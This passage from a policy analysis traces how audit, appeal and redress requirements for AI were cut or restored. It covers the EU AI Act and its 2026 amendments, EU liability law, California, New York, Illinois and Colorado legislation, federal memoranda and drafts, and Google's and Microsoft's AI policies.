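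The significance of this is easy to overstate. The same recital explains environmental well-being, but the law sets no binding requirement on it for high-risk systems and only encourages voluntary codes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 66* reproduces the list of binding requirements: risk management, data quality, documentation and record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. The list names robustness but not fairness or accountability. Fairness enters the law through Article 10, which requires developers to examine their data for bias and take steps to reduce it.

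Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, criticises the law more broadly for relying mainly on managing risk instead of centring on a definition of key principles for AI. That weakness affects every principle on the expert group's list. Finding out what happened to accountability in particular requires looking at the law's articles.

### What the AI Act offers a refused applicant

Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the Act. The table shows what the main accountability provisions would mean for the applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment. A market surveillance authority is the national regulator that checks whether products on sale comply with the law.

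| Article | What the Act provides | What the applicant still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 17, quality management | The system's developer keeps written procedures, including an "accountability framework" for management and staff. | Anyone outside the company who can question it |
| 27, rights assessment | The lender assesses risks to people's rights before first use, describes its complaint arrangements and notifies the authority. | A minimum standard for those arrangements |
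| 43, conformity assessment | The developer checks its own compliance before selling the system. | An independent audit |
| 85, complaints | Anyone can report a suspected breach to the authority. | A deadline, or a ruling on her loan |
| 86, explanation | The lender explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | A reviewer who can change the decision |
| 87, whistleblowing | People who report breaches have the protection of EU whistleblower law. | Any direct benefit |

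Article 17 is the only one of these that uses the word "accountability" for something a company must have, and there it means internal accountability, or deciding which employee is responsible for what. A bank that develops its own scoring system doesn't need a new framework, because the Act treats compliance with existing rules on banks' internal governance as enough for most of Article 17.

Article 27 resembles the American bill that would have made companies report whether they offered appeals. The article requires a lender to describe its complaint mechanisms but does not specify how good they must be. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a set of recommendations from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, warns that the required assessments could become "only an internal self-assessment" and calls for oversight that involves people from outside the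 organisation.

Article 43 departs furthest from the 2019 guidelines, under which systems affecting fundamental rights should be open to independent audit. Among the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as lending, hiring and policing, only biometric systems need an outside assessor, and their developers can often avoid one by following harmonised standards. Some products, such as medical devices, already had outside assessors under older laws. Legislators said they limited outside assessment because professional certifiers had little experience outside product safety, and they gave the Commission the power to extend it later. Their reason is believable, since the director of the Scandinavian health company made a similar complaint about certifiers who didn't understand data modelling.

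The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect than the GDPR's right to contest. It applies even when a human made the final decision, provided that the decision was based on the system's output and seriously affected the person.

The penalties are less even. A developer that ignores the duty to deal with bias, or the robustness requirement in Article 15, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small companies). The Act's list of provisions that carry this fine omits Articles 27 and 86, so each member state decides whether and how to penalise skipping a rights assessment or refusing an explanation. None of the six articles entitles anyone to compensation.

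### Rights that vanished and came back

Redress disappeared between the EU's ethics guidelines and the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act, while fairness and robustness became legal duties. The proposal contained binding requirements on robustness and on examining data for bias, and it required logs and technical documentation. It contained no rights assessment, no complaint procedure for affected people and no right to an explanation. This is the clearest case of accountability weakening before other principles in the move from guidelines to law and technical standards.

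More than a hundred civil society organisations called for the missing rights in late 2021, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add them. Parliament's version would also have let a complainant go to court if the authority did nothing for three months. It would have required a lender carrying out a rights assessment to ask bodies such as equality and consumer agencies for comments and give them six weeks to reply.

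The final Act kept the complaint, the explanation and the rights assessment in reduced form. The right to take a passive authority to court was dropped, and involving outsiders in the assessment became a suggestion in a recital. (Complainants may still be able to sue under a country's ordinary administrative law, which would make the first loss smaller than it seems.)

The Parliament had written clauses with a named forum and a deadline, and the GDPR already contained a similar right to sue a data protection authority that fails to act, so difficulty does not explain these cuts. Cost and reluctance among the governments and companies concerned are more likely reasons, though the wording alone does not show whose objections mattered. The same history also counts against critics' expectation that accountability will only shrink, because applicants had more rights in 2024 than in the 2021 proposal.

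### Who writes the standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't say how to measure it. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill such gaps. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations, experts nominated mostly by national standards bodies draft it, and the national bodies vote on it. If the Commission finds that the standard meets its request, it cites it in the Official Journal. Systems that follow the standard are then presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove that a system breaks the law.

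Two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, jointly run Joint Technical Committee 21, which drafts the standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members in January 2025, of whom 55% (about 79) came from companies or consultancies and 9% (about 13) from civil society. This imbalance is unsurprising because members usually depend on their employers to pay for their drafting time, which helps large companies.

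These figures only partly support the view that those who would be held accountable also write the rules. Half of the expert group also came from companies or their lobby associations, yet its guidelines kept independent audits and redress. A headcount also doesn't show who wrote which clause, and national bodies, not individual members, cast the final votes.

More important, the Commission set the committee's topics. In 2023 it requested standards on ten: risk management, data quality and governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Several of these help an auditor, but complaints by affected people and redress were not on the list, so even a committee made up entirely of consumer advocates would have had little room to write an appeals standard. Bias had no topic of its own either, but it falls naturally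 under data quality, and the committee has been working on a separate document about it.

That gap follows from the structure of the Act. The presumption of compliance applies mainly to the technical requirements on high-risk systems, while the rights to complain and to receive an explanation are in another part of the law. The standard on quality management comes closest to covering complaints, because Article 17 includes procedures for communicating with customers and other interested parties, but these procedures don't create a duty to reverse a wrong decision. A draft of that standard, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025.

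### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

While European standards were late, companies could already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard for AI published in 2023. To be certified, an organisation has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the impact of its systems on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body then checks these arrangements and rechecks them periodically.

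The standard also lists controls, some of which concern accountability directly. One is a process for staff to report concerns, and another gives interested parties, who would include the refused applicant, a way to report adverse impacts. But an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission, and no control requires it to overturn a decision or pay for a loss.

If the lender holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers its loan system, a certifier has found that the lender has a working process for assessing and managing that system. The certifier has not tested whether the system confuses two people with the same name, or whether the reviewer decided last year's complaints correctly, so the certificate does not prove that the system is fair. It also does not give the lender a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised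 standards.

Even so, the standard has already changed what others mean by accountability. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a collection of questions for assessing AI risks, has 57 questions on accountability, more than for any other principle. It attributes this number to additions made to match the AI Act and the ISO standard. Twenty-two of the questions come from that standard, on matters such as project management and staff competence. Two are about redress, and they address the same points as the two in the expert group's pilot list, including telling people that redress exists.

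Almost all of the growth in accountability questions is in management, and redress makes up less than 4% of the total. The number of questions is therefore weak evidence that accountability has become the strongest principle.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules for lending to December 2027. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

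The postponement covers Articles 17 and 27, but Articles 85 to 87 are in a different chapter and kept their original date, 2 August 2026. This helps the applicant less than it should, because the article that classifies credit scoring as high-risk was also postponed. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until December 2027.

Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells one copy of its scoring software before the deadline can therefore keep selling the same model afterwards. Like the delay, this exemption applies to the requirements on bias and robustness as much as to those on accountability.

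Other amendments were more selective, and they did not all point in the same direction.

Some changes weakened accountability. All small and medium-sized enterprises, which are most of the companies in Europe, can now use a simplified form of quality management previously open only to the smallest companies. The Commission can no longer impose a common template for plans to monitor systems after sale, and will publish a voluntary one instead.

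Developers who decide that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk must still register it in a public EU database, though with less information. The Commission had proposed to abolish this requirement, but the Parliament and the member states kept it, and the final recitals describe it as crucial for "public accountability".

The regulation strengthened enforcement in one respect, by spelling out the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to inspect premises and fine the companies it supervises. For AI built into the largest online platforms, supervision will start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires.

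Fairness also benefited from the amendments. The 2024 Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendments extend this permission to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. This makes testing for bias easier but doesn't oblige more people to do it, and it somewhat weakens privacy protection. Still, legislators relaxed these rules to support fairness, while most of the changes to record-keeping and monitoring reduced companies' obligations.

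### Compensation for a crash but not for a lost loan

The AI Act addresses compensation in Recital 170, which states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people whom AI systems harm. This is the claim that accountability has moved to another text, and it holds much better for some harms than for others.

Accountability is strongest in product liability law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* explains that a revised Product Liability Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024 and that member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, as Cooper and colleagues recommended. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the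 harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. A passenger injured when a system like SMIRK brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there could therefore sue the car maker or the supplier, even though Borg and colleagues saw no need for redress.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so the refused applicant cannot claim compensation under it.

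A second directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped her. The AI Liability Directive would have applied to claims under national law in which the victim has to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some circumstances, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output, which is one of the hardest parts of a claim to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Technology industry associations had asked for the withdrawal, and several governments had doubted that the directive was necessary once the new product liability rules were in place.

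The applicant does have rights under two other laws. Because her trouble began with someone else's missed payment, she can use the GDPR to have the false entry corrected, and can claim compensation if she proves that a breach of the regulation caused her a loss. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, if a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for human intervention, get an explanation, give her side and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. This provides most of the appeal process missing from the AI Act, although the lender reviews its own decision. National rules under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

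Few people tracing the expert group's principles through AI documents would look in consumer credit law. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an algorithm has no equivalent directive and depends on the GDPR and discrimination law.

### How the three views fare

The third view best fits what happened to most of the expert group's promises. Whistleblower protection went from an ethical recommendation to a legal right. Record-keeping became a binding duty, though it was postponed. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act left out complaints and explanations, but the Parliament restored them, and strict liability was introduced in a separate law. The 2021 proposal alone would have suggested a much gloomier verdict than the law of 2026 justifies.

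Practical difficulty explains the weakening of accountability best in the case of independent audit. Certifiers lacked experience, the standards they would have checked against did not exist, and the legislators gave the Commission power to extend outside assessment later. If the Commission never uses that power once certifiers and standards are ready, difficulty will start to seem a less convincing explanation.

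Compensation for financial loss and discrimination is the part that was neither moved elsewhere nor fully restored. It is the best evidence for the first view, because the Commission had drafted workable rules, industry associations opposed them, and they were dropped. But governments also opposed the rules, on the grounds that they duplicated other law, which was at least partly true for physical harm but not for loans or jobs.

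Redress weakened before fairness and robustness twice, in the 2020 checklist and in the 2021 proposal. Sustainability weakened alongside redress both times and has recovered less, since high-risk systems still have no binding environmental requirement. This single chain of documents cannot settle which principle generally weakens first. It is also unusual in a way that favours redress, because an elected parliament could restore what an earlier draft had left out.

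## Audit and appeal requirements in United States laws and drafts

The European Parliament could put back missing rights because it was amending a single proposed law. The United States has no general AI law, so a clause that legislators cut in one state can return only through another bill, another state or Congress. US laws and drafts are therefore useful for checking whether legislators under political pressure cut audit and appeal requirements first, and whether those cuts last.

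Audit requirements appear mainly in bills about companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models, and appeal requirements mainly in texts about decisions that affect individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan or benefits.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to "annually retain a third-party auditor" and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. They would also have had to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have banned the release of models that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and protected whistleblowers, including contractors.

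Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored smaller ones that might be as dangerous. He did not single out the audits. Because the veto stopped every requirement at once, we cannot infer from it which would have been dropped first.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models. In 2025 an Assembly committee added independent audits, which would have started in 2030 to give auditing firms time to develop. The auditor would have checked whether a company followed its own safety plan, and the results would have gone to the state's Attorney General.

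Legislators removed the audit requirement from California's SB 53 on 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, shows that they also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they used internally, instead of publishing the assessments. The bill still required companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it still protected employees who were whistleblowers. Newsom signed it later that month.

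Of these requirements, only the audit disappeared completely in September. The others weakened at the same step, so none weakened first. In the longer sequence that begins with SB 1047, the ban on releasing dangerous models disappeared before the audit did and never returned.

The analysis gives no reason for dropping the audits. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weakened after the technology industry lobbied. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked Wiener for the recent amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. Their remaining complaints concerned trade secrets, whistleblowers, fines and the exemption of smaller developers. The AI developer Anthropic supported the amended bill. It wrote that SB 53 put the principle of "trust but verify" into practice through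 disclosure, although the amendments had just removed the outside audits that would have provided the verification.

### New York's RAISE Act

As introduced in March 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators removed that requirement and the section on whistleblowers before passing the bill in June, but kept a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

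Technology companies then pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the bill closer to California's law. She signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law still requires published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours. New York therefore weakened the audit before the main safety requirement, the reverse of what happened in California.

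### Three more bills without their audits

California bills about different harms also lost their audit requirements. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2026 hearing, names three bills besides SB 53 whose earlier versions required independent audits.

SB 503, on bias in healthcare AI, lost its audit requirement but kept a duty to make reasonable efforts to identify biased systems. SB 243, on companion chatbots, became law without audits, but with a duty to tell users who might be misled that they are talking to a machine, and with procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. AB 1064, on chatbots for children, lost its audit clause before Newsom vetoed the bill.

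These bills are the best American evidence for the critics. Several lost their audit clauses, while one kept a fairness duty and another kept transparency and safety duties. However, the committee was looking specifically for audits and did not record how the other duties had changed. AB 1018, a bill on important decisions about individuals, still had its audit clause at the time of the analysis, but it had not passed.

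The committee took its explanation from a letter from the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations. They described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures or rules for auditors' conduct. From this the committee concluded that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of a framework, not a lack of interest.

Much of this difficulty view is true. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that it is very hard to design evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. But the business groups wrote their letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill that would have created a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. The Chamber also opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it. That bill proposed a state commission to write auditing standards, and the Chamber argued, fairly,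 that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. Still, the lack of standards is a weaker excuse from groups that keep opposing the bills that would supply them.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois passed the requirement that California and New York had dropped. Its legislature approved SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 27 May 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the act generally follows the California and New York laws but is unique in requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. (New York City already required bias audits of some hiring tools.)

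In the version sent to the second chamber, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

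The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably needed, including unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit is narrower than the act's name suggests. It checks whether a company has met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own safety plan. If the plan requires testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor can report that the company skipped the test, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the pass mark was too lenient.

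A company that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the Attorney General can bring a case.

### Auditors without audits in California

California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

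SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. The company being assessed may pay the auditor at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The law does not require anyone "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit", according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls it a voluntary framework.

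Civil society and workers lost some influence as the bill advanced. In June 2026 it still created a commission with seats for their representatives, but the final law has no commission. The agency must consult consumer and labour groups only "as appropriate", while its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

One change made before the bill passed favoured people harmed by AI. As first proposed in 2025, the bill would have given developers with a certificate a defence against injury lawsuits. Under the final law, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

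From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI requirements to register with the state. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that amendments weakened the bill in some ways and strengthened it in others. An earlier version would have started in 2027. It would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version replaced the 12-month bans with a ban on seeking a job with the company during the audit and a general rule against conflicts of interest. It also added a power to investigate violations.

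Cost, as well as politics, delayed the bill. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The committee held the bill back that August, and it passed a year later.

In 2026, Virginia legislators told a state commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

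### Proposals in Congress

Federal proposals have also moved towards audits, though none has become law. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a verifier, licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department, twice a year. The verifier would check compliance with the act and assess whether the company's safety plan was adequate. Illinois does not require its auditors to judge adequacy.

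DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that verifiers could refer violations to the Attorney General, and would have to do so if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The developers' duties would expire after three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that a freeze on the broadest state powers over AI would expire at the same time unless Congress renewed it.

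Anthropic published its own framework that month. It called for mandatory independent evaluation and suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators. It also proposed public or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on the companies they review.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, as in the framework, independent evaluators would periodically examine AI companies and their models, but they would only have to register with the Commerce Department, not obtain a licence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), AI companies could pay the evaluators themselves if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block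 a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic said that the bill represented the proposals in its framework, but the bill is weaker than the framework on the independence of evaluators because it omits the licence and the pooled funding. The framework had only suggested exploring licences, so the company did not break a firm promise. The company under review also pays for the review in Illinois and California, and in ordinary financial auditing.

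Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and that the company's business interests prevailed over its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports other safety advocates' objection that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws. The episode only partly supports the view that companies soften the checks on themselves. Anthropic still proposed a mandatory outside check, but it softened the test of who may act as an evaluator and the government's power to act on bad news.

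### Appeals in the Blueprint and the agency rules

The frontier laws concern catastrophes, so their audits would not help someone whose bank refused her a loan because of another person's missed payment. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) fits her case because it covers automated systems that affect access to credit, jobs, housing and public benefits. It says that people "should have access to timely human consideration and remedy" when they want to appeal a system's effects on them. It also calls for independent evaluation of whether systems are safe, effective and free of discrimination, with the results made public whenever possible. But the Blueprint is not binding and states that it is not government policy.

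In March 2024, the White House budget office turned some of these ideas into rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-24-10. Agencies that used AI in decisions affecting people's rights had to tell people when it contributed to a decision against them. They also had to offer human consideration and a possible remedy, but only "where practicable". Before using such a system, an agency had to assess whether it discriminated and reduce any discrimination it found.

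At this step, an office inside the agency could carry out the independent evaluation, provided that it had not been directly involved in developing the system. The president who had published the Blueprint was still in office when the requirement was weakened, and companies had little to gain from the change, since agencies were to evaluate their own use of AI. The likelier reason is practical, because agencies would have struggled to find outside evaluators for so many systems within months.

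The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21. The new memorandum still requires agencies to give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", which counts against the view that political pressure removes appeals first. It also keeps the independent review inside the agency. It drops the separate duties to assess and reduce discrimination, and leaves civil rights as something to consider in an impact assessment.

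In these two texts, the appeal requirement outlasted much of the fairness requirement, probably because the new administration objected to equity rules in general and had no comparable objection to appeals.

The appeal lost some of its practical value because the 2025 memorandum dropped the duty to notify people of decisions that went against them and the option to have a human decide instead of an automated system. A claimant who doesn't know that an AI system affected her benefits is unlikely to ask for a review. The EU expert group's final checklist had a similar gap. Both American memoranda also allow an agency's chief AI officer to waive individual requirements.

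Neither memorandum applies to private lenders, and Congress never enacted the protections that the Blueprint promised their customers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 offers the refused applicant more redress than any of the newer AI texts. She can dispute the false entry, and the credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. If the bureau breaks the law, she can sue for damages. However, the act doesn't require the bank to reconsider her loan.

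### Colorado's appeal right

Colorado went further than the federal government by giving customers of private companies a right to appeal. Its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered important decisions in areas such as loans, jobs, housing and healthcare. After an unfavourable decision, the company had to explain its reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review "if technically feasible". Companies also had to complete impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating. Only the Attorney General could enforce the act, and banks already under equivalent supervision counted as complying.

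Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They could not agree on the revisions, so they postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The postponement applied to every duty in the act, including appeals. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws criticised the act for its rules on discrimination.

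In May 2026, before the 2024 act had applied, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments and the general duty of care against discrimination. It keeps the explanation requirement, the right to correct data and the right to human review, but a company now has to provide that review only where it is commercially reasonable.

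A lender could try to use that condition to avoid paying for reviewers. The change in the standard from technically feasible to commercially reasonable is also what the self-interest view would predict. Even so, Colorado's legislators could have removed the appeal, but they removed the main fairness duty instead. The state's general ban on discrimination still applies to decisions made with AI, so it covers part of what the fairness duty required.

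### What was cut and what came back

The table compares the first and latest texts in each place, as of December 2026.

| Provision | First text | Latest text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, California | SB 1047: every year from 2026 | 2026 laws: rules for auditors, with no duty to hire one | Now optional |
| Audit, New York | RAISE Act as introduced: every year | Amended RAISE Act: none | Removed |
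| Audit, Illinois | SB 315: every year from 2028 | The same | New duty |
| Published safety plan, California | SB 1047: required | SB 53: required | Kept |
| Incident reports, California | SB 1047: within 72 hours | SB 53: within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Mostly slower |
| Whistleblowers, California | SB 1047: employees and contractors | SB 53: employees | Narrowed |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models, California | SB 1047: included | SB 53: none | Removed |
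| Independent evaluation, federal | Blueprint: published whenever possible | M-25-21: a review inside the agency | Now internal |
| Appeal, federal | Blueprint: public and private decisions | M-25-21: agency decisions, "when appropriate" | Narrowed |
| Discrimination checks, federal | Blueprint: testing before and during use | M-25-21: civil rights considered in an impact assessment | Weakened |
| Appeal, Colorado | 2024 act: human review if technically feasible | 2026 law: human review where commercially reasonable | Delayed and narrowed |
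| Duty of care against discrimination, Colorado | 2024 act: included | 2026 law: none | Removed |

Legislators repeatedly removed audit requirements while disclosure duties survived. They narrowed appeal rights but kept them, even as they removed duties against discrimination. A single verdict on accountability would hide this difference between audits and appeals. Political pressure seems to fall on whatever the people applying it dislike most. Technology companies in 2025 often counted outside inspection among those things, and the Trump administration most disliked rules about equity.

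The claim that audit requirements are dropped first is about order, so restoring them later does not refute it. If California dropped its audit clause before its disclosure duties, nothing Illinois did afterwards changes that order. But critics usually also treat the cuts as a sign that the organisations in question can keep outsiders away, and that argument depends heavily on whether the cuts last.

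The gap left by cutting the audit clause from California's SB 53 lasted about ten months on paper, from September 2025 to July 2026. The Illinois act uses the same thresholds as SB 53, $500 million in revenue and 10²⁶ operations, so the two laws cover largely the same companies. Audits in Illinois begin in 2028, so a developer that does business in both states will face one two years earlier than the California clause would have required.

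The quick return also counts against the difficulty view. Auditing standards had not matured much in those ten months, and California will not have its criteria for verifiers until 2028. Illinois told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and left the profession to develop them before the start date. If that was workable in 2026, a similar clause with a later start date was probably workable in 2025.

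The politics had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that risks which had once been abstract were "clearly here", and Newsom cited recent incidents when he signed the California laws. A defender of the view based on self-interest can reasonably reply that the companies supported a fairly mild audit, which measures them against plans they write themselves. But anyone who makes this reply accepts that the companies' interests can change, and that legislators can use the opportunity when they do.

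The Illinois act restored the audit requirement, but no company has yet been audited under it. Legislators could postpone the start, as they did in Colorado and the EU, or Congress could override the act. Illinois tried to protect the requirement by letting companies follow federal rules on incidents and audits instead of its own only if the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent. A federal law that overrode the whole act would also override this condition.

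None of the frontier laws gave injured people a right to sue, and neither did Colorado's act, so legislators had no such right to cut or restore. SB 1047 already left enforcement to the state, and the Illinois bill expressly rules out private lawsuits under it.

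## Accountability in company AI policies

People who can't sue under these laws depend partly on what companies promise in their own policies. A company can change its policy without a legislature's approval, so if self-interest weakens accountability, the effect should be clear here. Some companies also publish dated versions, so readers can check whether they drop accountability to outsiders before other commitments.

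### Google's deleted appeal

Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, its contract with the US Defense Department. One of the seven principles, "Be accountable to people", promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations and appeal", as restated in Google's *AI Principles 2022 Progress Update* (2022). Google didn't name a reviewer or a deadline and kept the right to decide what was appropriate, but it did mention appeals, unlike most sets of principles from those years.

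On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles, removing the heading and the commitments to explanations and appeal. The new version, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align Google's AI with user goals, social responsibility and human rights. If a bank used Google's AI to assess loans, the user would be the bank. A feedback mechanism designed around the bank's goals might never be available to the applicant who was refused because of someone else's missed payment.

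Google also deleted its promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and critics concentrated on that change. The American privacy group EPIC objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language had replaced the limits on military use. In *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that Google had once ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened human rights, and called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

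Google kept more of its commitments on fairness, safety and privacy than on accountability. Each of the three had its own principle in 2018, and in the 2025 version Google still promises, in fewer words, to avoid unfair bias, test systems rigorously and promote privacy. Google changed all the principles on the same day, so accountability did not weaken first. But the company removed the commitment on appeals and the limits on weapons and surveillance entirely, while the fairness and privacy commitments only became vaguer.

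The military limits had an obvious commercial cost, since they ruled out some government contracts. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for dropping the promise of appeals, which had lasted nearly seven years and was vague enough to cost Google very little. Someone shortening the list might have cut the promise without thinking about appeals.

### Microsoft's five accountability goals

Microsoft has gone much further than Google in turning accountability into work for its staff. In June 2022 it published the second version of its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. The standard breaks a broad principle like accountability into "key enablers", such as impact assessments, data governance and human oversight (Microsoft, 2022). The table shows who can question the company under each of the five accountability goals.

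| Goal | What the development team does | Who can question it |
|---|---|---|
| A1, impact assessment | Assesses the system's effects early in development and updates the assessment at least once a year | Reviewers inside Microsoft |
| A2, oversight of significant adverse impacts | Reports systems that could do serious harm, so that they get extra review | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI |
| A3, fitness for purpose | Shows that the system solves the problem it is meant to solve, and tells customers if new evidence contradicts this | Mainly internal reviewers, though customers receive a warning |
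| A4, data governance | Manages and documents the data | Internal reviewers |
| A5, human oversight and control | Identifies the people who will run and control the system, and designs it so that they can | Internal reviewers, though a customer's staff may do the overseeing |

The internal checks have some force. Under Microsoft's first goal, a team must get all the required approvals of its impact assessment before development starts. But only the third goal gives outsiders anything directly. It gives them information, which would go to the bank as the customer.

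In Microsoft's impact assessment template, the team lists the system's stakeholders and the potential benefits and harms for each. A refused applicant would probably appear in that table, but the developers would fill in her row, and none of the five goals entitles her to see or dispute it.

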